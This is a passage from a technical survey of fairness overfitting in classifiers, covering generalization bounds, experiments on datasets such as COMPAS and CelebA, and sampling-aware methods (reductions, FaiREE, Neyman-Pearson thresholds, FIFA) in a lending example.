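The mutual information between a dataset and thousands of network weights is hard to estimate and may be too large to be useful. To get a version that can be computed, Laakom and colleagues imagine drawing 2n people in pairs and tossing a coin for each pair to decide who goes into the training set and who into the test set. They then measure how much the model's behaviour reveals about the coin tosses. In the tightest version, this depends on how well the difference between two measured gaps predicts a single toss. One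 toss carries at most 0.69 nats of information, so this term is always finite.

**Equalized odds.** For equalized odds, Laakom and colleagues add the gap among people with a positive label to the gap among people with a negative one. The dataset now has four cells, one for each combination of group and label, and replacing one record changes the total by at most 2/(n_min + 2), where n_min is the size of the smallest cell. The bound becomes

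$$\sqrt{2n\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{(n_{\min}+2)^2}\right] I},$$

and I now has to cover the labels as well. With 1,000 records and 50 in the smallest cell, this is 0.86 × √I. A balanced split between men and women is of little help if one of the groups has few positives.

Laakom and colleagues tested the theory mainly on the COMPAS reoffending data. For each training-set size, they drew 21 samples and split each one 50 times, which makes 1,050 training runs. Ordinary training and all the fairness methods they tried overfitted fairness, especially with little data. Some fairness methods reduced the error slightly, but others increased it, sometimes to double that of ordinary training. The computed bounds followed the measured errors closely across methods and sample sizes.

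They also filled each training batch with equal numbers from both groups. For a method that penalises the difference in average output, this cut the test gap between men and women from 0.056 to 0.042 with 250 training records, and from 0.026 to 0.003 with 2,500. They take this as support for their result about group balance, but the support seems weaker than they suggest, because balancing the batches doesn't change the group sizes in the training set, and hence doesn't change β. The test gap can also fall without any change in overfitting.

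### Models that developers update repeatedly

A lender may retrain its classifier every month on overlapping data, compare versions and stop when the results look good. Each of these choices is another chance to fit the data. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, derived a bound for this situation. It concerns demographic parity with two groups that make up fractions p₀ and p₁ of the population. If the final model reveals at most κ nats about the training records' groups and features, then

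$$\mathbb E\,|\text{population gap}-\text{training gap}|\le\left(\frac1{p_0}+\frac1{p_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

This bound compares the training gap directly with the population gap, unlike the bound of Laakom and colleagues, so it covers fairness overfitting and upward bias together. It assumes that the developer knows the true group shares and divides by them instead of by the group counts in the sample.

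When the developer updates the model, the information revealed at each step adds up. With 10,000 people in two equal groups, one update that reveals 1 nat gives a bound of 0.04, and twelve such updates give 0.10. The total also covers choosing one of the twelve versions afterwards. But it has to include everything that influences a later choice, such as a validation score or a table of results by group. If the developer consults a test set after every update, the model gradually comes to depend on that set, as it does on training data.

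The bound is much weaker for small groups. With 1,000 people and 1 nat, it is 0.12 for equal groups and 0.61 for a 95/5 split. It is also looser for small groups than it needs to be, because it grows in proportion to 1/p, while the sampling error of a fixed model grows only in proportion to 1/√p.

The same proof should work for TPRs if p is the share of all records that are positives from the group, and κ also covers the labels. In the mortgage example, young repayers are 2.5% of the 8,000 records and experienced repayers 25%, so the factor in front would be 40 + 4 = 44. Even if the model revealed only 1 nat, the bound would be 0.45. Ordinary training also sets no limit on κ, so the developer has to impose one, for example by adding noise or compressing the model.

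Zamani and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar requirement that a model reveal little about people's groups. A model can meet that requirement perfectly and still overfit the other features, which makes its training gap unreliable.

### An experiment with enforced gaps

Upper bounds cannot show that fairness overfitting is large in practice. Some of the clearest early evidence that it can be comes from Chang and Shokri, who generated 2,500 artificial records, trained small neural networks on half of them and tested on the other half, repeating the split 30 times. A fifth of the records belonged to a minority group, and only a tenth of that group had a negative label. Their fairness gap covers people with either label, so it relates to equalized odds.

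| Gap allowed in training | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.373 | 0.430 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.283 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.275 |

The algorithm met each limit on the gap almost exactly in the training data, but tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the gap in the test data only from 0.332 to 0.275.

Some of that 0.275 could be noise, because the smallest subgroup, minority members with a negative label, had only about 25 records in each test set. With the strictest limit, the networks classified 53.8% of this subgroup correctly, so its accuracy on one test set has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Subtracting the groups' published average accuracies over the 30 runs lets positive and negative errors cancel, and gives a gap of 80.9 − 53.8 = 27.1 points. Averaging the absolute gaps from each run gives 27.5 points, so upward bias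 accounts for less than half a point. A bias this small is expected when the true difference is nearly three standard errors from zero. For the unconstrained networks, both methods give 43.0 points.

The 30 splits cannot remove another source of noise, because they all reuse the same 2,500 records. About 50 of these belong to the smallest subgroup, and if those 50 are unusual, every split is affected. Treating them as a random sample gives a margin of very roughly 14 points either way. The exact size of the test gap is therefore uncertain, but a population gap near 0.001 is not plausible.

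The results are much better for equal opportunity. When Chang and Shokri constrained only the positives, the groups' TPRs were 91.6% and 91.7% on the training data and 89.7% and 91.3% on the test data. The test gap was therefore 1.6 points, compared with 3.9 points without the constraint. Each training set had about 225 positives from the minority and 500 from the majority, so the algorithm had no tiny group of positives to memorise.

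They also trained decision trees on real data, with the limit set to 0.001:

| Data | Test gap without a limit | Training gap with the limit | Test gap with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | 0.074 | 0.001 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.133 | 0.002 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS, by gender | 0.107 | 0.001 | 0.080 |
| Law school, by race | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Law school, by gender | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

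The limit reduced every test gap, but none came close to the training gap. Noise matters more here. The bank data's smallest subgroup had about 85 test records, and if the trees classify about half of them correctly, a tree with no true gap would still have an average test gap of at least 0.04. For COMPAS by race it is about 0.035, half of the 0.067 in the table. Some of these trees may be considerably fairer than their test gaps suggest.

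### Memorising small groups

The artificial data also show that a training gap can close without much benefit to new people. Under the limit of 0.001, accuracy in the smallest subgroup rose from 47.8% to 81.2% on the training data but only from 41.6% to 53.8% on the test data, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not carry over.

Chang and Shokri measured memorisation by comparing a network's loss (its penalty for a bad prediction) on a record with and without that record in the training set. With the constraint, the difference for the smallest subgroup was 0.58, about twice as large as without it. The difference hardly changed for the other subgroups. This can happen because a network can fit 25 unusual people either by finding a pattern that they share or by learning a separate exception for each of them, and both satisfy the constraint equally well.

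Memorisation also weakens privacy. An outsider who sees how well a network predicts somebody's label can guess whether that person was in the training set. For the smallest subgroup, such guesses were right 61% of the time without the constraint and 68% with it, where 50% is chance. More flexible models made the guesses more accurate. On the law school data, guesses about one small subgroup were right 58% of the time for constrained trees with a depth of 5, 82% at a depth of 10 and 96% at 15. The accuracy of these guesses is closely related to the mutual information in the bounds, since both concern how much a model reveals about who was in its training data.

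Chang and Shokri also equalised the rates by adjusting a trained network's predictions instead of constraining its training. The test gap among people with a negative label was then about 7 points, compared with 30 for constrained training. But the adjustment narrowed the gap by cutting the larger group's training accuracy from 85.6% to 48.4%, and it did not help the smaller group.

### Large neural networks

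In the extreme case, a network classifies every training record correctly. Each group's TPR on the training set is then 1, so the training gap is zero, however low the TPR is for new members of one group.

This also disables training methods that penalise the gap. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software that adds a penalty when a network's scores for positives differ between two groups. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, though this still meant about 1,500 training images. In small networks the penalty reduced the TPR gap between blond men and women. Networks large enough to fit the whole training set soon had no training gap left, so the penalty vanished and had almost no effect on test data. Veldanda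 and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness". Demographic parity does not have this problem, because a perfect classifier still approves different shares of two groups if the groups contain different shares of positives.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) go further and claim that fairness penalties can make a large network less fair than it would be without them. They trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared the networks' AUC for men and women. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The table gives the average difference over the five conditions.

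| Training method | Training set | Validation set (about 44,700 images) | Test set (234 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The claim depends on the last column, which comes from only 234 images. On the much larger validation set, the equalized-odds penalty made no difference, and all the gaps were close to 0.01 or below. Much of the apparent harm is probably noise, though radiologists labelled the test images themselves, so the two sets may also differ in other ways. The validation figures support the more modest conclusion that the penalties achieved very little.

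The gap on the training set can be too small even when the dataset is large, if the developer knows the groups of only a few people in it. *FRAPPE* (2023) used MinDiff to reduce the gap in false-positive rates on the Adult census data. The network learned to predict income from the whole training set, but the fairness penalty used only the 0.1% of records (fewer than 50 people) for which the experiment supplied the sensitive attribute. The gap among those people soon vanished, but the gap on the test set kept growing as training went on.

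## Training a model so that a small gap holds on new people

Training with a fairness constraint can close the gap among people in the training set but not among new people. A method that aims to limit the population gap has to allow for sampling error when setting the fairness limit, choosing the records used to enforce it, or setting the threshold for approval.

### The reductions method

The reductions method, which the Fairlearn toolkit includes, limits the same deviations that define Δ. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies

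$$|\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}|\le c+\varepsilon_a\quad\text{for every group } a$$

on the training data. Here c is the population gap that the developer is willing to accept, and ε_a is slack, an allowance for sampling error in group a. For equalized odds, the method adds the same limits for false-positive rates.

The method treats training as a game in which a learner chooses the classifier and an opponent chooses penalties, called multipliers, for breaking the limits. Each group has two multipliers, one for a TPR that is too high and one for a TPR that is too low.

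1. All the multipliers start equal.
2. The learner converts the multipliers into a cost for each possible mistake, and trains an ordinary classifier to minimise the total cost.
3. The opponent measures each group's deviation and shifts weight towards the multipliers of the limits that the classifier breaks.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3, and the method averages their choices over all rounds.
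5. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching to another choice.

Step 2 needs only a training algorithm that accepts weights, so the method works with decision trees as well as regressions. Suppose the lender trains on 1,000 repayers, split between the groups as before, and 1,000 defaulters. Without a fairness limit, refusing a repayer has a weight of 1. If the multiplier for a low TPR in group C is 0.05 and the others are zero, the weight is 2.9 for refusing a repayer from group C and 0.9 for refusing any other repayer. The same multiplier on group A would raise that group's weight only to 1.04, because the method divides the multiplier by the group's share of the records. A few people in a small group can therefore strongly affect training, and a flexible model may memorise them.

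The final classifier picks one of the classifiers from the game at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. A developer who wants to avoid this can try a grid of fixed multipliers and keep the best single classifier, but the grid soon becomes too large. For equalized odds with four groups, it has six dimensions.

**The guarantee.** For most families of models, Agarwal and colleagues set the slack to

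$$\varepsilon_a=C'\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where the constant C′ grows with the flexibility of the models. With high probability, the classifier is then nearly as accurate as the best one that meets the limit c in the population. Each group's population deviation exceeds c by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n_a.

These formulas are too cautious to use directly. Even if flexibility added nothing, 95% confidence would require a C′ of about 3.7. The lender's slack would then be 0.26 for group A, 0.35 for group B and 0.65 for group C, which would permit almost any classifier. Reducing group C's slack to 0.05 would take about 8,300 repayers from that group. The ratios between the groups' slacks are more useful than the slacks themselves, since they suggest giving group C about 2.5 times as much slack as group A. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues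 gave every group the same slack, between 0.001 and 0.1.

The reductions method was tested on four datasets, with a quarter of each held out. It greatly reduced the largest deviation on the held-out data with little loss of accuracy, except on a Dutch census, where the loss was larger. The main alternative, from Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a trained classifier separately for each group. It brought the held-out deviations statistically close to zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method at a similar level of fairness.

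Kearns and colleagues extended the approach to groups that combine many attributes. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (March 2026), Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco extended it to classifiers with more than two classes and to several fairness definitions at once. They compared it with six other methods on ten datasets and report fairness improvements of up to 92%.

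More classes make the sampling problem worse. For the biographies, with 28 professions and two genders, their version of equalized odds would compare 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 group rates, many based on only a few people.

### How much slack to allow

The strictest limit on the measured gap may not give the fairest model. Even a perfectly fair classifier with a TPR of 0.80 has an average measured gap of 0.047 on the lender's 1,000 repayers, so a limit of zero would almost always reject it. Training would return a classifier whose mistakes happen to balance among these people. That classifier could have a larger population gap than the one it replaced, and it could also be less accurate.

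Woodworth and colleagues pointed out that limiting the gap to exactly zero may also leave very few options. With 700, 250 and 50 repayers in the three groups, a non-random classifier can equalise the TPRs only at multiples of two percentage points.

A reasonable slack is about two standard errors, which is 0.016 for group A, 0.043 for group B and 0.108 for group C. The fair classifier would then meet each group's limit in about 95% of samples. This keeps good candidates available, but an unfair classifier can also pass, so the chosen one may not be fair.

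Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, show that a fairness limit met on the training sample often fails in the population. If making the model fairer lowers its accuracy, training pushes the model right up to the limit. In large samples, such a model then breaks the limit in the population about half the time. With two unrelated limits, both hold only about a quarter of the time.

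Their solution is to tighten the limit instead of loosening it. For a shortfall in group a's TPR, the training condition becomes approximately

$$\text{measured shortfall}+z\times\text{standard error}\le\text{tolerance},$$

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Imposing this formula directly makes training difficult, so Xue and colleagues use a near-equivalent. They require the limit to hold for every mild reweighting of the training records, including the least favourable one. Standard training algorithms can handle this version.

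With a standard error of 0.055 for group C and a tolerance of 0.10, the lender would have to keep the measured shortfall below about one percentage point. With 500 repayers from the group, the limit would rise to seven points. The lender can't meet a tolerance of 0.05 with 50 repayers, because group C would have to be at least four points ahead in the training data to rule out a shortfall of more than five points, and at least four points behind to rule out an equally large advantage.

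The two recommendations conflict because they serve different purposes. Agarwal and colleagues loosen the limit so that noise does not exclude the most accurate fair classifier, while Xue and colleagues tighten it so that the chosen classifier will probably be fair. A lender that must meet a legal limit needs the tighter version. But Xue and colleagues' result assumes a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters and a large sample, so it does not cover a network that can memorise its training set.

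### Separate data for the model and the limit

Another approach is to keep the model from fitting the records that enforce the limit. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, use the same kind of game but give the players different data:

1. The developer splits the records into a training set and a validation set.
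2. For given multipliers, the learner fits the model to the training set, including the penalties for unfairness there.
3. The opponent measures the fairness limits on the validation set and adjusts the multipliers.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3, and the method returns a random mixture of the models.

This reduces overfitting because the validation set affects the model only through a few multipliers. Three groups with two directions each need six multipliers. If each multiplier could take ten values, there would be a million combinations, each leading to one model fitted without the validation set. The bound for a million models then applies, even if the model is a neural network with billions of possible settings. In the proof, the error in the fairness limits depends on the size of the validation set and the number of multipliers, but not on the complexity of the model.

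That bound is still too wide to be useful with only 50 repayers from group C in the validation set. Splitting the data also leaves fewer records to fit the model, so it may be less accurate.

Woodworth and colleagues had proposed correcting a model on separate records, but their correction works only for equalized odds. Cotter and colleagues extend the idea to any limit on an average. Their proofs assume either a procedure that always finds a nearly optimal model or a training loss with a single, well-defined minimum, and neural networks usually meet neither condition. In experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simpler versions without a guarantee and found that separate records still helped the limits hold on new ones.

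Xue and colleagues found only a marginal benefit for demographic parity on the Adult data, perhaps because models overfit little on a dataset of that size. The method probably also fails for a network that fits every training record whatever the multipliers are. The validation set would reveal the gap, but changing the penalties would hardly change the model.

### Group thresholds with a finite-sample guarantee

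Thresholds are much easier to control than a whole model. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) starts from any classifier that produces scores and uses records held out of training to choose a separate approval threshold for each of two groups.

The method relies on order statistics, which are the scores in sorted order. Suppose the lender sorts the scores of a group's n repayers and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, so that the classifier refuses k of them. The share of the group's future repayers whom it would refuse then follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, however the scores are distributed, as long as they have no ties. If the threshold refuses 10 of group C's 50 repayers, the group's population TPR will be between 0.69 and 0.90 in 95% of samples.

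FaiREE has three steps:

1. Score the held-out records and sort the positives' scores in each group.
2. For every pair of thresholds, use the two Beta distributions to calculate the chance that the groups' TPRs differ by more than a tolerance. Keep the pairs for which this chance is small enough.
3. Among the remaining pairs, choose the one with the lowest estimated error.

The table applies step 2 to group C and the 950 repayers outside it, with a tolerance of 0.10.

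| Repayers from group C | Share of repayers refused in each group | Chance that the TPRs differ by more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 8% |
| 50 | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 20% | 0.1% |

If the lender accepts a 5% chance of failure, the pair in the top row fails even though its measured gap is zero. The pair in the middle row passes because rates near 1 vary less. With little data, the guarantee therefore pushes the lender towards approving nearly every repayer or nearly none. Approving nearly everyone leads to more defaults.

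The required sample size can be misleading for the same reason. Li and colleagues prove that a suitable pair of thresholds exists if each group has at least ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − α) positives, where α is the tolerance and δ the allowed chance of failure. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 this is only 36 positives per group, but a useful classifier needs far more. The proof uses thresholds that refuse every repayer in the sample, so the two TPRs are nearly equal because both are close to zero.

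Choosing the best of many pairs on the same data also raises the chance of failure, so the method divides δ by the number of pairs. With 50 pairs, even the minimum rises to 73 positives per group, which is more than group C has.

Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which also sets group thresholds but does not account for sampling error. They simulated datasets of 1,000 people, in which the smaller group had about 120 positives. The table gives each method's average accuracy and the TPR difference it stayed below in 95% of runs.

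| Tolerance | FairBayes: difference | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: difference | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.265 | 66.3% | 0.073 | 62.1% |
| 0.12 | 0.297 | 65.6% | 0.115 | 65.7% |
| 0.16 | 0.316 | 64.6% | 0.157 | 66.9% |

FaiREE met its guarantee on the gap at all three tolerances, while FairBayes missed the same target by a wide margin. At the strictest tolerance, though, FaiREE was barely more accurate than approving everyone, which would have been right about 61% of the time.

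### Limiting defaults as well

A lender usually cares more about avoiding loans to defaulters than about overall accuracy. Neyman–Pearson classification limits one kind of error, here approving defaulters, and minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on the difference between two groups' TPRs. The lender then approves as many repayers as it can while meeting both limits.

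The simpler of their two algorithms has four steps:

1. Train a scoring model on half of the data and keep the other half for setting thresholds.
2. In each group, find the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below its ceiling with high probability, using the defaulters' scores.
3. Consider only thresholds at or above these, and keep the pairs for which the repayers' scores show that the TPR difference is probably within its limit.
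4. Choose the pair that refuses the fewest repayers.

Suppose a group has 50 held-out defaulters, and the lender wants to be 95% sure of approving at most 10% of the group's future defaulters. If a threshold's true false-positive rate were 10%, the chance of approving at most one of the 50 would be

$$0.9^{50}+50\times0.1\times0.9^{49}=0.034,$$

and the chance of approving at most two would be 0.112. Only the first figure is below 0.05, so the lender sets the threshold at the second-highest defaulter's score and approves one defaulter in 50. To promise 10%, it has to achieve 2% on the sample. With 500 defaulters it could approve 38, or 7.6%. With fewer than 29, no threshold taken from their scores would be safe.

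The guarantee for the TPR difference is not exact because it uses a normal approximation, which becomes accurate in large samples. But step 4 uses only the score ranks that earlier steps took into account, so the method does not need FaiREE's correction for the number of candidates.

Fan and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 1,200 repayers and 800 defaulters in each group. They compared their algorithms with cost-sensitive learning, which penalises unfairness but leaves no margin for sampling error. With a limit of 0.10 on the TPR difference and a 10% ceiling on false positives, cost-sensitive learning had an average difference of 0.084 but broke the limit in 33% of runs. Their second algorithm, which uses the data more efficiently, broke it in 5%, but it refused 49% of repayers, compared with 40% under cost-sensitive learning.

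They also tested the algorithms on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, comparing men with women. They limited the TPR difference to 0.05 and again capped approved defaulters at 10%.

| Method | Defaulters approved | Repayers refused | Average TPR difference | Runs with a difference above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 63.3% | 5.8% | 0.017 | 0% |
| Limit on defaults only | 8.8% | 70.1% | 0.050 | 45.6% |
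| Both limits, simpler algorithm | 8.1% | 71.9% | 0.022 | 2.7% |
| Both limits, second algorithm | 8.8% | 70.1% | 0.025 | 4.7% |

The limit on defaults made the model refuse far more good borrowers and also made it less fair. Adding the fairness limit then reduced performance by less than two percentage points, and by almost nothing with the second algorithm. Men and women ended up with similar TPRs, but both were below 0.30, so a classifier can have a small gap and still refuse most of the people it should approve.

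### Using group membership to decide

FaiREE needs to know each applicant's group at decision time, as do the method of Fan and colleagues and the adjustment by Hardt and colleagues. In one theoretical example, Fan and colleagues show that the best classifier approves people in one group if they score above 3.20 and people in the other if they score above 2.53. An applicant who scores 3.0 therefore gets credit only if they are in the second group. Many people would object to this, even if it reduces the TPR difference from 0.24 to 0.10.

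Using a different model for each group may also be illegal. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and that people commonly interpret it as ruling out such models. US employment law similarly discourages them in hiring.

The reductions method and two-dataset training need the sensitive attribute only during training. A model can use a substitute, such as a postcode, so group membership can still affect its decisions. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the sensitive attribute as an input in their published comparisons, so their results do not show how well the reductions method works without it.

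### Larger margins for small groups

*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses groups only during training. A large network can satisfy any limit on the TPR gap in the training data by fitting every record. To address this, *FIFA* requires the score for the correct label to exceed the score for the other label by a margin.

A network that barely gets a training record right may well get a similar new person wrong. In the bound behind FIFA, the error for a subgroup with n records and a margin γ is at most of the order of

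$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\text{model complexity}}{n}}.$$

A small subgroup can therefore compensate for its lack of data with a larger margin. FIFA subtracts an amount from the correct label's score before calculating the training loss, so the network has to do better than merely being right:

$$\text{amount for label } y \text{ and group } a=\frac{C}{\tilde n_y^{1/4}}+\delta_{y,a}.$$

Here ñ_y is the number of records with label y, adjusted for how unevenly they are divided between the groups, and C is a constant that the developer tunes. If one label has a sixteenth as many adjusted records as another, its basic margin is twice as large. The extra term δ is zero for the largest group within each label, and the developer tunes it for the other groups.

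Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with the grid version of the reductions method and trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The table gives the violation of equalized odds between men and women, in percentage points. LDAM is an older method that sets margins by label only.

| Tolerance in training | Ordinary loss: training / test | LDAM: training / test | FIFA: training / test |
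|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 5.4 | 5.3 / 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 / 17.9 | 2.6 / 5.6 | 2.6 / 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 11.4 / 26.2 | 6.9 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 2.7 |

With the ordinary loss, the strictest tolerance did not give the smallest violation on the test set, but this is weak evidence because only one model was selected per setting. Both margin methods did far better on the test set.

These results overstate FIFA's performance, because Deng and colleagues tried many settings and reported those with the best combined loss on the test set. The test violations were therefore not measured on fresh data, and FIFA had more settings to tune than the methods it was compared with. The large advantage over the ordinary loss persisted when they retrained the chosen networks 20 times, but the smaller advantage over LDAM is less certain. With logistic regression on simpler data, FIFA reduced the test violation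 from 6.7 to 2.8 points on the Adult data at the strictest tolerance, but only from 4.43 to 4.35 on the Dutch census.

FIFA does not guarantee a particular population gap. The bound gives a reason why larger margins should help, but it omits constants and assumes that the network fits the training data perfectly. A developer still has to measure the gap on records not used for training or tuning.

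### How small samples shift the trade-off with accuracy

Developers often choose a model from a curve showing how much accuracy they would lose at each level of fairness. With limited data, the trained model's accuracy and fairness can differ from the values at the point they chose. Fallah and colleagues studied this for two groups that must share one linear regression. They define the gap as the difference between the groups' average squared prediction errors, so their results do not apply directly to TPRs.

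In their setting, a planner decides how much weight to give each group's error, and the best model for those weights is a point on the population curve. A model estimated from data always has a weighted error at least as large. But estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the planner's overall loss may be only slightly higher than intended while the balance between the groups' errors is quite different.

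Fallah and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. The first comes from noise in the outcomes, as in any regression. The second arises because the planner must also estimate how characteristics such as income vary within each group, and it grows with the difference between the groups in how those characteristics truly relate to outcomes. This second part is small if income predicts repayment in much the same way in both groups, but if it predicts repayment very differently, an error in estimating how income varies shifts the shared model towards one group and makes it fit the other less well.

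This affects which data a lender should collect. If the groups are similar, or if the lender already knows the characteristics of all its applicants, it should collect more repayment records from the group whose error it weights more heavily or whose characteristics and outcomes vary more. If the groups are very different and the lender has no other source for those characteristics, it should collect a similar number of records from each, even if it cares more about one of them.

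The same paper gives a bound that covers every point on the curve at once, so it still holds when the planner looks at the whole curve before choosing a point. The error shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. The precise results are for linear regression, but an approximate analysis of logistic regression, which many lenders use to predict default, shows the same uneven effects.
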